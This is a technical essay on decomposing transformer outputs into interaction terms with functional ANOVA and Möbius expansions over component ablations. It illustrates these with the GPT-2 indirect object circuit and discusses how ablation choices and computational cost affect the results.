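Using TreeHFD on a transformer would mean choosing a few summary scores for its blocks, training trees to predict a logit from them, and decomposing the trees. The decomposition is unique for the fitted trees, but it may not be unique for the network. It would depend on how well the trees reproduce the logit, and it could also depend on arbitrary choices made during training. If two scores were exact copies, the trees could split on either one without changing their predictions, and the decomposition would assign the effect to whichever score they used.

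In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) use this approach to build image classifiers. A model trained on images and text scores how closely each image matches descriptions of concepts, such as "beak" or "legs". For each class, gradient-boosted trees predict the label from these scores, and TreeHFD splits the resulting logit into terms. The method keeps only the terms with the most variance, then refits the trees and the decomposition with the selected concepts. The paper cites a recommendation of about five concepts per class, while one earlier linear model used about 50 per class on a dataset with only ten classes.

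Their uniqueness theorem again requires a density bounded above and away from zero, so every combination of concept scores must be possible. They define the logit as the log-odds of the class given the concept scores, which makes it a function of the scores by construction. A transformer's logit may not be a function of the chosen scores, because it can also depend on details of the text that those scores leave out.

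Bénard and colleagues also suggest that when several concepts interact, an added concept can approximate their interaction, and that main effects alone are often enough. An interaction can thus become a main effect when the list of inputs changes, as happened with the month terms when the correct answer became the input. Even when the split is unique, then, whether two blocks in a circuit interact can depend on which summaries the analyst has chosen.

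## How much do the terms change with the ablation and the input distribution?

Switches avoid the ambiguity that arises when writes determine one another, but the experimenter must still decide what a component writes when it is off and how often each switch is off. The terms add up to the model's output whatever the experimenter decides, but their sizes, number and even signs can change.

### Random switches

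Suppose each switch zᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest. If U_T is the Möbius term of the set T, the output for any setting of the switches is

F(z) = Σ_T U_T ∏_{i∈T} zᵢ,

because the product is 1 when every block in T is on and 0 otherwise. To find the functional ANOVA terms, write each zᵢ as p + (zᵢ − p) and multiply out. For two blocks this gives

z₁z₂ = p² + p(z₁ − p) + p(z₂ − p) + (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p).

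In general, the product for T contributes p^{|T|−|S|} ∏_{i∈S}(zᵢ − p) to each subset S of T. Collecting the contributions to S from every T that contains it gives

f_S(z) = Σ_{T⊇S} U_T p^{|T|−|S|} ∏_{i∈S}(zᵢ − p).

Since zᵢ − p averages to zero, f_S averages to zero over each of its switches, as functional ANOVA requires. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives the same expansion in game theory, for players who join a coalition independently, each with their own probability.

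For the running example, 1 + z₁ + z₂ + 3z₁z₂ becomes

(1 + 2p + 3p²) + (1 + 3p)(z₁ − p) + (1 + 3p)(z₂ − p) + 3(z₁ − p)(z₂ − p).

In the intact model, where both switches are 1, the terms have these values:

| p | Constant | Each main effect | Interaction | Total | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | none (switches never vary) |
| 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 6 | 22% |
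| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 5.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 6 | 3% |

At p = 0, every power of p is zero except where T = S, which leaves the Möbius terms. The interaction's coefficient is 3 in every row, but its value shrinks as p rises because the intact model gets closer to the average one. The coefficient of each main effect is 1 + 3p. It rises from 1, the effect of adding a block to an empty network, towards 4, the effect of removing the block from the intact network.

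A term's size in the intact model also doesn't reliably indicate its share of the variance. As p approaches 0, the interaction approaches half of the intact model's output, but its share of the variance approaches 0 because the two blocks are almost never on together. The share peaks at 22% when p = 0.2.

### Expanding around a different point

Marichal and Mathonet show that the formula is a Taylor expansion of a polynomial around the point where every switch equals p. Similarly, expanding x² around x = 1 gives 1 + 2(x − 1) + (x − 1)². The terms for one value of p determine the terms for any other, so an analyst who keeps all the terms loses no information by choosing a particular p.

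The choice matters once the analyst drops terms. In the running example, the intact model's true output is 6, and the constant and main effects alone predict 3 at p = 0, 5.25 at p = 0.5 and 5.97 at p = 0.9. With both blocks off, the true output is 1, and the predictions for the same values of p are 1, 0.25 and −1.43. A high p therefore makes the truncated sum accurate near the intact model but inaccurate far from it.

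Sobol′'s theorem gives the average error of such a short sum, since these terms are orthogonal. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of it for training sets whose examples are randomly included or excluded.

At p = 1/2, the decomposition is the Fourier expansion on the Boolean cube, which is the set of all on/off combinations. Let sᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1, so that sᵢ is +1 for on and −1 for off. Then zᵢ − 1/2 equals sᵢ/2, and every term is a number times a product of signs. The running example becomes

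2.75 + 1.25s₁ + 1.25s₂ + 0.75s₁s₂.

For other values of p, dividing each zᵢ − p by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives the basis of p-biased Fourier analysis, which *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) uses.

With three or more blocks, even the sign of an interaction can depend on p. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two of three players take part. The coefficient for any pair is 1 − 2p, where p is the third player's probability of taking part. The interaction is positive when the third player is usually absent, because the output then usually requires both of the others, and negative when the third is usually present, because either of the others is then usually enough. At p = 1/2 it is zero. Depending on p, an analyst could therefore describe the same two components as cooperating, redundant or unrelated.

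Averaging over all values of p, the probability that a block is on, still leaves a choice of whether the blocks share one p or each have their own. Suppose the output is 1 only if three blocks are all on, so that each main effect has the coefficient p². Averaging over a shared p gives 1/3, which is the Shapley value. Averaging over a separate probability for each block gives 1/4, the same as setting p to 1/2.

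### Redundant components

Suppose the output is 1 if any of n components is on and 0 if all are off. With "all off" as the baseline, each component alone has a Möbius term of 1. A pair also outputs 1, so subtracting the two single-component terms gives a pair term of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The term for three components is 1, and the sign keeps alternating as the sets grow. Every nonempty set has a term of size 1, so ten components give 1,023 nonzero terms.

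Starting from "all on", the same function is

1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − zₙ).

Removing components has no effect until the last one is gone, so this decomposition has only one term besides the constant, and that term involves all n components. With random switches, every nonconstant term has size (1 − p)ⁿ in the intact model. For ten components and p = 0.5, that is about 0.001, and the constant accounts for nearly all of the output.

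Which starting point gives fewer terms depends on the circuit. If the output requires all n components, "all off" gives one term besides the constant and "all on" gives 2ⁿ − 1. The counts are reversed if any one component is enough. A real circuit may contain both patterns, since some heads depend on earlier ones while others take over only when a head fails.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) gives formulas for converting Fourier coefficients into Möbius terms and into OR terms. An OR term counts in full whenever at least one component in its set is on. In the running example, the OR terms are 4, 4 and −3, the same as the terms from ablating the intact model.

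### How many components to ablate

Butler and colleagues applied their method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using zero ablation and measuring accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. They analysed three groups of three layers and found that interactions, especially those within a layer, made up a larger share of the variance in deeper layers. They sampled all subsets of heads with equal probability, so p was 1/2. The shares therefore describe a model with about half of the heads in a group ablated, and they could differ for a model that is nearly intact.

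Even a high p doesn't necessarily keep a large model close to intact. With 192 blocks and p = 0.9, about 19 blocks are off on average, and all of them are on in only about one in 600 million draws.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a method called COAR, which ablates random sets of components and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters, and each run ablated 5% of them (1,136). The fitted weights predicted the results of new random ablations with an average correlation of 0.65. Scores from ablating one filter at a time, which correspond to p = 1, reached only 0.34.

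COAR has an advantage in this comparison because it was fitted to the same kind of ablation that the test used. Still, the one-at-a-time scores involve no fitting, so their weakness suggests that a filter's effect depends a good deal on which other filters are missing. Smaller changes in p mattered less. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, weights fitted with 10% of the filters ablated had a correlation of 0.74 when the test also ablated 10% and 0.68 when it ablated 15%.

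### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Changing p rearranges the same 2ⁿ outputs into different terms, but changing what "off" means changes the outputs. In the running example, suppose x is equally often 1 and 3 across the prompts. The first block then writes 1 or 3, with a mean of 2, and the second writes 4 or 36, with a mean of 20. These are the terms for the prompt with x = 1, starting from "all off":

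| What an ablated block writes | Constant | First block | Second block | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Its mean | 23 | −1 | −11 | −5 | 6 |
| Its value at x = 3 | 40 | −2 | −20 | −12 | 6 |

In each row, the interaction is what the second block writes after the first block's actual write, minus what it writes after the first block's reference value. That gives 4 − 1, 4 − 9 and 4 − 16. The second block's reference value cancels out.

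The three rows measure different things. Zero ablation measures what the blocks add compared with writing nothing. Mean ablation measures how this prompt differs from a typical one, and resampling identifies what accounts for the difference between two particular prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the interactions hidden in patching effects scale with the distance between the original and replacement activations. They are negligible when the model is nearly affine between those activations.

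The distribution of prompts also affects the average interaction. Under zero ablation, the interaction at x is 4x² − x² = 3x², so its average is three times the mean of x². Under mean ablation, it is 4x² − (x + μ)², where μ is the mean of x, and its average is three times the variance of x. If x is 1 and 3 equally often, the averages are 15 and 3. If x is 2 in every prompt, they are 12 and 0. Narrowing the prompts to a fixed template can therefore make an interaction disappear under mean ablation, even though the second block still depends just as strongly on the first.

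Tests of real circuits are sensitive to both the ablation and the input prompts. "Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, treated token positions separately, and reported a faithfulness score of 87% for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2. Miller and colleagues varied the type of ablation, whether they ablated nodes or edges, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the names came in the order BABA than in the order ABBA.

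Other measurements are much more stable. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They removed each circuit by zero ablation and by mean ablation and compared the losses in accuracy. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the two losses had a correlation of 0.97. But both methods removed the same components, so the result doesn't show that they would select the same circuit. The loss in accuracy is also a single number for a whole circuit, so the individual terms could still differ between the two methods.

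### Drawing each write from a different input

An analyst can treat the writes themselves as inputs and make them independent by drawing each one from a separately chosen text. Some later part of the network must then be recomputed from these writes, because a plain sum of independent writes has no interactions.

In the running example, suppose the embedding x comes from one prompt and the first block's write w₁ from another, and the second block runs on their sum. Each is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The output is 6 if both are 1, 42 if both are 3, and 20 if they differ. Functional ANOVA now gives a unique decomposition, with a constant of 22. When both inputs are 1, each main effect is −9 and the interaction is 2, so the terms sum to 6. On natural prompts, where x and w₁ are always equal, the interaction would be zero and the main effects arbitrary.

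The drawback is that half of these runs give the second block an input of 4, while natural prompts give it only 2 or 6. Training doesn't directly constrain what the block does at 4. If it wrote 0 there instead of 16, the mixed runs would output 4 instead of 20 and the interaction would rise from 2 to 10, even though the model's behaviour on every natural prompt would stay the same.

Most combinations soon become unnatural as the number of inputs grows. If three writes are drawn independently from 100,000 texts, only one combination in ten billion comes from a single text. Drawing all the replacements from one alternative text keeps them consistent with one another, but a partly ablated run still mixes two texts.

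### When patching and ablation disagree

Two companion papers compare activation patching (another name for resampling) with weight-space ablation, which edits the weights so that a component can no longer write some or all of its output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) starts with a model whose decision depends on the sign of a sum of contributions. Patching changes the sum by the difference between a component's contributions on the current input and the input patched from, while ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on the current input, and neither amount bounds the other.

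For example, suppose two components each contribute 1 on the first input and −0.5 on the second, so the sums are 2 and −1. Patching either component from the first input into the second changes −1 to 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating either one to zero changes −1 to −0.5, which leaves the decision the same. Each component therefore looks sufficient under patching but dispensable under ablation. The sum has no interactions, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of reference. Khemais also found this pattern in a small transformer trained on a synthetic task, where patching one component overshot the other input's output but ablating it left most answers correct.

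The second paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), studies a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was again to identify an indirect object, using five pairs of prompts that differ in which of two people gave something to the other. For each pair, Khemais searched all 336 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks for up to six components whose activations, when patched from the first prompt into the second, moved the answer towards that of the first. Khemais then set these components' outputs to zero and let the rest of the network recompute. For a single component, this is equivalent to setting its output weights to zero, and Khemais argues that the equivalence also holds for several components at once.

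| Names | Recovery by patching | Gap between patching and ablation effects | Contrast left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

A recovery of 1 means patching fully reproduced the first prompt's preference between the names. The last column gives the difference between the two prompts' scores after ablation, as a fraction of the original difference. For Anna and Mike, patching six components transferred the whole preference, but zeroing them left 76% of the difference between the prompts' scores.

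The gaps don't isolate the effect of the reference value, because Khemais patched into the second prompt but measured the ablation on the first. The sample is also small, and Khemais calls the results mixed. Still, the gaps show that a set of components found by patching can look much less important under zero ablation, even in a well-studied task.

In three of the five circuits, Khemais could also measure an interaction between a head and an MLP block under zero ablation. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the combined size of the separate effects. The theory covers a head and an MLP block in the same layer, but in all three pairs they were in different layers.

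### One circuit or several?

One response to this dependence is that the reference should depend on the question being asked. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the analyst wants the indirect object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the analyst takes it as given that a name comes next.

Miller and colleagues support this view with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to output the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Positions are the same in every input, though, so resampling leaves the information intact and the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit. Once the researchers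 defined the true circuit by resampling as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Many choices of ablation don't correspond to any question researchers are asking. Nobody studying indirect objects wants to know what the circuit is when the mean is taken over 100 prompts rather than 1,000. Miller and colleagues warn that the original researchers might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, if they had used another method. Li and Subramani found that two fast approximations to patching produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With one of the two methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Approximation errors may explain part of this disagreement, but it is still hard to say that a task has a single circuit when changing the method changes the circuit more than changing the task does.

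In functional ANOVA, the research question can determine what "off" should mean and sometimes which p to use. The natural reference point is "all off" when asking which components are enough on their own, and "all on" when asking which components the intact model depends on. Intermediate values of p have a natural meaning only if components fail at random, which they don't in a deployed language model. An analyst who picks p = 0.9 because the fit is good should check that the important interactions keep their signs at other values of p, since the majority example shows that the signs can change.

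## What do interaction terms show in a circuit that is already understood?

One way to judge interaction terms is to compute them for a circuit already studied by other means. The best-known candidate is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The circuit consists of attention heads, so each switch in this section turns a single head on or off.

### How the circuit finds the name

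Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit backwards from the output in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12). Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the indirect object ("Mary" in the flower sentence) a higher logit than the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by an average of 3.56 across all the prompts.

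The circuit detects which name occurs twice and copies the other one. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers starting from 0.

| Role | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Make the same link using what the previous-token heads wrote |
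| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass this signal on, so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) send two signals: the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues varied the signals separately by patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. The average logit differences were:

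| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They found that a sum of one effect per signal fits these numbers well. A functional ANOVA of the six averages, weighted equally, assigns 89% of the variance to the position signal, 11% to the name signal and 0.2% to their interaction. This part of the circuit is therefore almost additive in the two signals.

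### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads took over the copying, and the negative name mover 10.7 began to favour the correct name. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had caused this compensation, but McGrath and colleagues also found it in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that partial compensation also occurs when individual heads are ablated on ordinary text, across several model families.

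*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the mechanism. Negative name movers suppress a name that the model is already about to predict, so they suppress "Mary" less when the name movers no longer promote it. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so they attend to it more when the name movers are ablated.

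A simple model shows how such redundancy appears in the Möbius terms. Let s, m and b be switches for the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and the backups. The output is 1 if s is on and at least one of m and b is on, and 0 otherwise. As a formula, this is

sm + sb − smb.

The third-order term is negative because m and b duplicate each other. The Möbius term for the pair m and b is zero, because neither has any effect while s is off. But if each switch is on with probability p, the pair's functional ANOVA coefficient is −p, so the redundancy also appears at second order.

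The 26 heads are not a complete account of the task. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one role. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

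### All combinations of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues measured the logit difference for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off combinations of ten heads from this circuit, using 30 prompts for each of five random seeds. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with three different names. The heads outside the chosen ten ran normally.

They did not report Möbius or ANOVA terms. Instead, they computed each head's gain, which is the increase in the logit difference when the head is switched on. The gain depends on which of the other nine heads are on, so each head has 512 gains. Three scores summarise them:

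- Uniqueness is the smallest gain.
- Redundancy is the gain with the other nine heads off, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is the largest gain, minus the gain with the other nine heads off.

With only two components, the scores behave as their names suggest:

| Relation between two components | Gain alone | Gain with the other on | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
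| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running example | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The averages for the ten heads were:

| Head | Role | Gain alone | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
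| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Head 10.0 makes the answer worse when it is the only one of the ten switched on, but in its best context it raises the logit difference by 0.783. In the known circuit, the S-inhibition heads give name movers the signal to avoid "John", which occurs twice in the sentence. Without that signal, head 10.0 may copy the wrong name. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that patching the S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

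Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to activation patching, but this is true only if one restores a single head while the other nine stay ablated. Wang and colleagues had found 9.9 and 10.0 by patching single heads in an otherwise intact model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. If two components are both needed, removing either one has an effect, but restoring only one does not. The reverse is true if either one is enough.

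Aghilar and colleagues interpret the negative uniqueness of head 9.6 as backup behaviour. This seems doubtful, because Wang and colleagues classify 9.6 as one of the three main name movers. Also, a backup head's smallest gain would be about zero, when it is idle, whereas 9.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in its worst context. This drop accounts for most of the head's redundancy score of 1.368. Other heads could make at most 0.153 of its contribution unnecessary, because that is all it adds alone.

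### Which heads work together

For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues compared the gain from switching on both with the sum of their separate gains, in all 256 on/off settings of the other eight heads. The largest excess over the sum is the pair's synergy, and the largest shortfall is its redundancy. When the other eight heads are off, the difference between the joint gain and the sum is the pair's ordinary Möbius term.

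Pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads had the highest average synergy (0.383) and almost no redundancy (0.003). This fits the known circuit, in which S-inhibition heads pass on the signal from the induction heads. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were the most redundant pair, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. These two heads provide the same information by different routes.

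The results for heads with the same role are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues report that redundancy dominates among these heads, as they predicted. But in their averages, synergy is higher than redundancy, both among the name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and among the S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039).

Chen and colleagues found a cleaner division by searching for the circuit twice, once by removing connections from the normal run and once by restoring them in a run on altered text. They labelled connections found only by removal as AND gates, those found only by restoration as OR gates, and those found by both as ADDER gates, whose effects add up. AND gates typically joined heads with different roles, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. Both searches must keep a similar number of connections, or some ADDER connections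 end up in the wrong group.

Outside this task, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found a group of three heads that work together and another group of three that can replace one another.

### From ten heads to 26

In an appendix, Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads. Their list differs slightly from Wang and colleagues', with heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 replacing the backup heads 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9. Induction and S-inhibition heads again had high synergy (0.475) and low redundancy (0.045). The smaller analysis had also found clear redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads, but this was based on a single pair. Across all twelve pairs in the larger analysis, synergy was 0.198 and redundancy 0.244.

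Scores for individual heads changed a great deal. Head 8.6's gain on its own fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and head 9.9's synergy rose from 0.586 to 2.560. "On its own" now means with 25 other heads ablated instead of nine, so a head's scores depend on which other heads the analyst includes.

The known backups do not stand out as redundant. None of the six heads that Aghilar and colleagues label as backups has a redundancy score above 0.188, and five of the six score higher on synergy than on redundancy. In the simple model above, the backup switch b also has a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1, even though it duplicates m. This is because the redundancy score starts from the gain with everything else off, including the S-inhibition heads, and a backup can do little without them. The pair score would show the duplication, because with s on, m and b together produce 1 less than the sum of their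 separate gains.

The negative name movers have the highest redundancy scores, 3.068 and 2.701. Alone, these heads raise the logit difference by more than 1, but in their worst contexts they lower it by 2.016 and 1.532. They might be suppressing "John" when the S-inhibition heads are off and "Mary" when they are on. If so, their high scores come from a change in which name they suppress, not from duplication.

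The 26 heads have about 67 million combinations, too many to run in full, and a sample can easily miss the most extreme contexts. Average synergy among the same six pairs of S-inhibition heads fell from 0.200 to 0.148, although adding contexts cannot lower a true maximum on the same prompts. Functional ANOVA averages over contexts, so a few missing combinations affect it less.

Aghilar and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on the reference distribution, using tabular and image tasks. On the tabular tasks, changing the distribution shifted redundancy by 0.098 and synergy by 0.105 on average. They report no such test for the attention heads, so it is unclear how much the scores above depend on mean ablation.

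### Three-way XOR

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed number per pair can't distinguish uniqueness, redundancy and synergy. They prove this for three-way XOR and do not claim it holds for every function. Each of the three inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An input that is "off" takes a random value.

If at least one input is off, the average output is 1/2, whatever the other two are. The Möbius terms for single inputs and pairs are therefore all zero. The constant is 1/2, and the term for all three inputs is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0.

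Some pair scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, exclude this triple effect, so every pair scores zero. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction over contexts. Here the interaction is ±1/2 when the third input is on and 0 when it is off. The two cases have equal weight, so each pair scores ±1/4. A reader who sees only the pair scores would conclude from the first kind that nothing interacts, and from the second that there are three separate pair interactions.

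The scores of Aghilar and colleagues give each input a uniqueness and redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2. The gain here is the reduction in expected squared error, and that error falls from 1/2 to 0 once all three inputs are on. The three synergies add up to 3/2, which is three times the total gain. Their pair formula also gives each pair a synergy of 1/2, so it too attributes to pairs an effect that needs all three inputs.

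Functional ANOVA represents this function exactly, as a constant of 1/2 plus one third-order term that accounts for all the variance. The theorem is therefore an argument against stopping at pairwise interactions, but not against the full decomposition. In practice, an analyst who computes only main effects and pairwise interactions would find no effects at all.

Aghilar and colleagues also classify functional ANOVA as observational, meaning that it describes inputs as they naturally vary, not the effects of interventions. This doesn't apply to ANOVA over switches, because the experimenter sets every switch. Their 1,024 measurements for each seed are enough to calculate every Möbius term for the ten heads, and every functional ANOVA term for any choice of p. Either set of terms would add up to the logit difference in each of the 1,024 settings.

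Their own scores do not add up in this way, because different heads reach their largest gains in different contexts. Each head's three scores sum to its largest gain. For the ten heads, these largest gains sum to 9.44, compared with the model's whole logit difference of 3.56 on the prompts of Wang and colleagues.

The extremes do show interactions that a single average can hide. In the majority vote discussed earlier, any pair's ANOVA term is zero at p = 1/2, but its synergy and redundancy scores are both 1, because the sign of the interaction depends on the third player. The full ANOVA also contains this information, in its third-order term.

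### Interactions in something other than the output

The Möbius formula applies to any quantity that has a value for every set of heads, so what the interaction terms show depends on the quantity chosen. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, calculated Harsanyi dividends for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. The paper's theory treats each head as an agent that minimises its free energy, a measure from statistical physics. After several simplifying assumptions, the value of a set of heads depends only on the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most, a measure of how unpredictable these positions are across inputs. The calculation uses neither ablations nor the model's output.

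For a pair of heads, the dividend equals their mutual information, which is how much one head's positions reveal about the other's and can't be negative. All the triple dividends Bouchaffra computed were negative, which he interpreted as redundancy among the heads.

The sample size may explain much of this result. Bouchaffra used 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and nearly every pair in BERT's first layer had a dividend of 6.215. That is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value possible with 500 examples. A pair reaches it if each head's positions are different for every problem, because either head's positions then determine the problem, and so the other head's positions. Two heads could reach this value while performing unrelated tasks. Three such heads would automatically have a triple dividend of −6.215.

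The same explanation fits Bouchaffra's GPT-2 example, −5.403, which is the value we would get if two of the three heads identified every problem and the third had an entropy of 5.403. In the indirect object circuit, by contrast, a negative interaction means two heads together raise the logit difference by less than the sum of their separate effects.

Bouchaffra tested the model's output separately by pruning heads from GPT-2. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When he removed 12% or fewer, random removal sometimes did better. The scores are therefore somewhat related to performance, but they combine only single-head and pair dividends, so this experiment did not test the negative triples.

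## Can the decomposition be computed for a large language model?

Each extra switch doubles the number of on/off settings, and the number of terms with it. Aghilar and colleagues could test every setting of ten heads but had to sample when they moved to 26. For whole models, the counts are:

| Components | Switches | All terms | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of a 24-layer model | 24 | 16,777,216 | 276 | 2,024 |
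| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Heads of Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 523,776 | 178,433,024 |

An exact decomposition is feasible over 24 layers but not over all the heads. For the heads, the analyst has to use a summary or assume that most terms are close to zero.

### Counting runs

Given the model's outputs for all settings of 24 switches, a standard fast transform finds every term with about 200 million additions, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Running the model takes almost all the computing time. Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU to test a single ablation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120 multiple-choice questions. At that speed, 2²⁴ ablations would take 330 days for all 120 questions, or just under three days for one question.

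Sharing work between runs makes this much faster. Two settings that differ only in the last few layers have the same residual stream up to those layers, so the analyst can compute it once. The stream entering layer ℓ has 2^(ℓ−1) versions, so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²³ single-layer computations. This is equivalent to about 700,000 full runs, or under three hours for one question at the same speed. For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B itself, the same calculation gives about 22 days.

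No such trick works for the 1,024 heads. At 1.7 seconds per ablation, even a decomposition that stops at pairs would take ten days, and one that stops at triples would take nearly ten years.

Each prompt defines its own function of the switches, so a dataset of 120 prompts needs 120 times as many runs as a single prompt. The terms depend linearly on the outputs, so decomposing the average output once gives the average of each term over the prompts. But averaging can hide interactions. If two heads interact by +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half, their average interaction is zero. Storing each prompt's output separately preserves this information without any additional runs.

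### Sobol indices and mean dimension

The first-order and total Sobol indices take much less computation than the full set of terms. A head's main effect depends on the difference between the average output with the head on and with it off, and one random sample of settings is enough to estimate this difference for every head. The total indices require pairs of runs that differ in one switch, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of inputs, d.

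Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, compared three ways of arranging these pairs. With N pairs per input, drawing fresh points for every pair takes 2Nd runs. Comparing each of N baselines with d variants, each of which changes one input, takes N(d + 1). Winding stairs changes one input after another, so that each run ends one comparison and begins the next, and takes Nd + 1. For 1,024 heads and N = 100, the three methods take 204,800, 102,500 and 102,401 runs respectively. Reusing runs can reduce efficiency, though, because one extreme output then affects many estimates. For a product of d independent standard normal inputs, the baseline method is only about 3/d as efficient as drawing fresh points.

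The total indices sum to the mean dimension, which is the average order of the terms, weighted by each term's share of the variance. The sum gives this average because a term of order three, for example, contributes its share to three total indices. The mean dimension is 1 for an additive function and d for a function that consists of a single interaction among all d inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)² with independent inputs, the total indices are 75% each, so the mean dimension is 1.5. For the two switches of the running example at p = 1/2, it is about 1.15.

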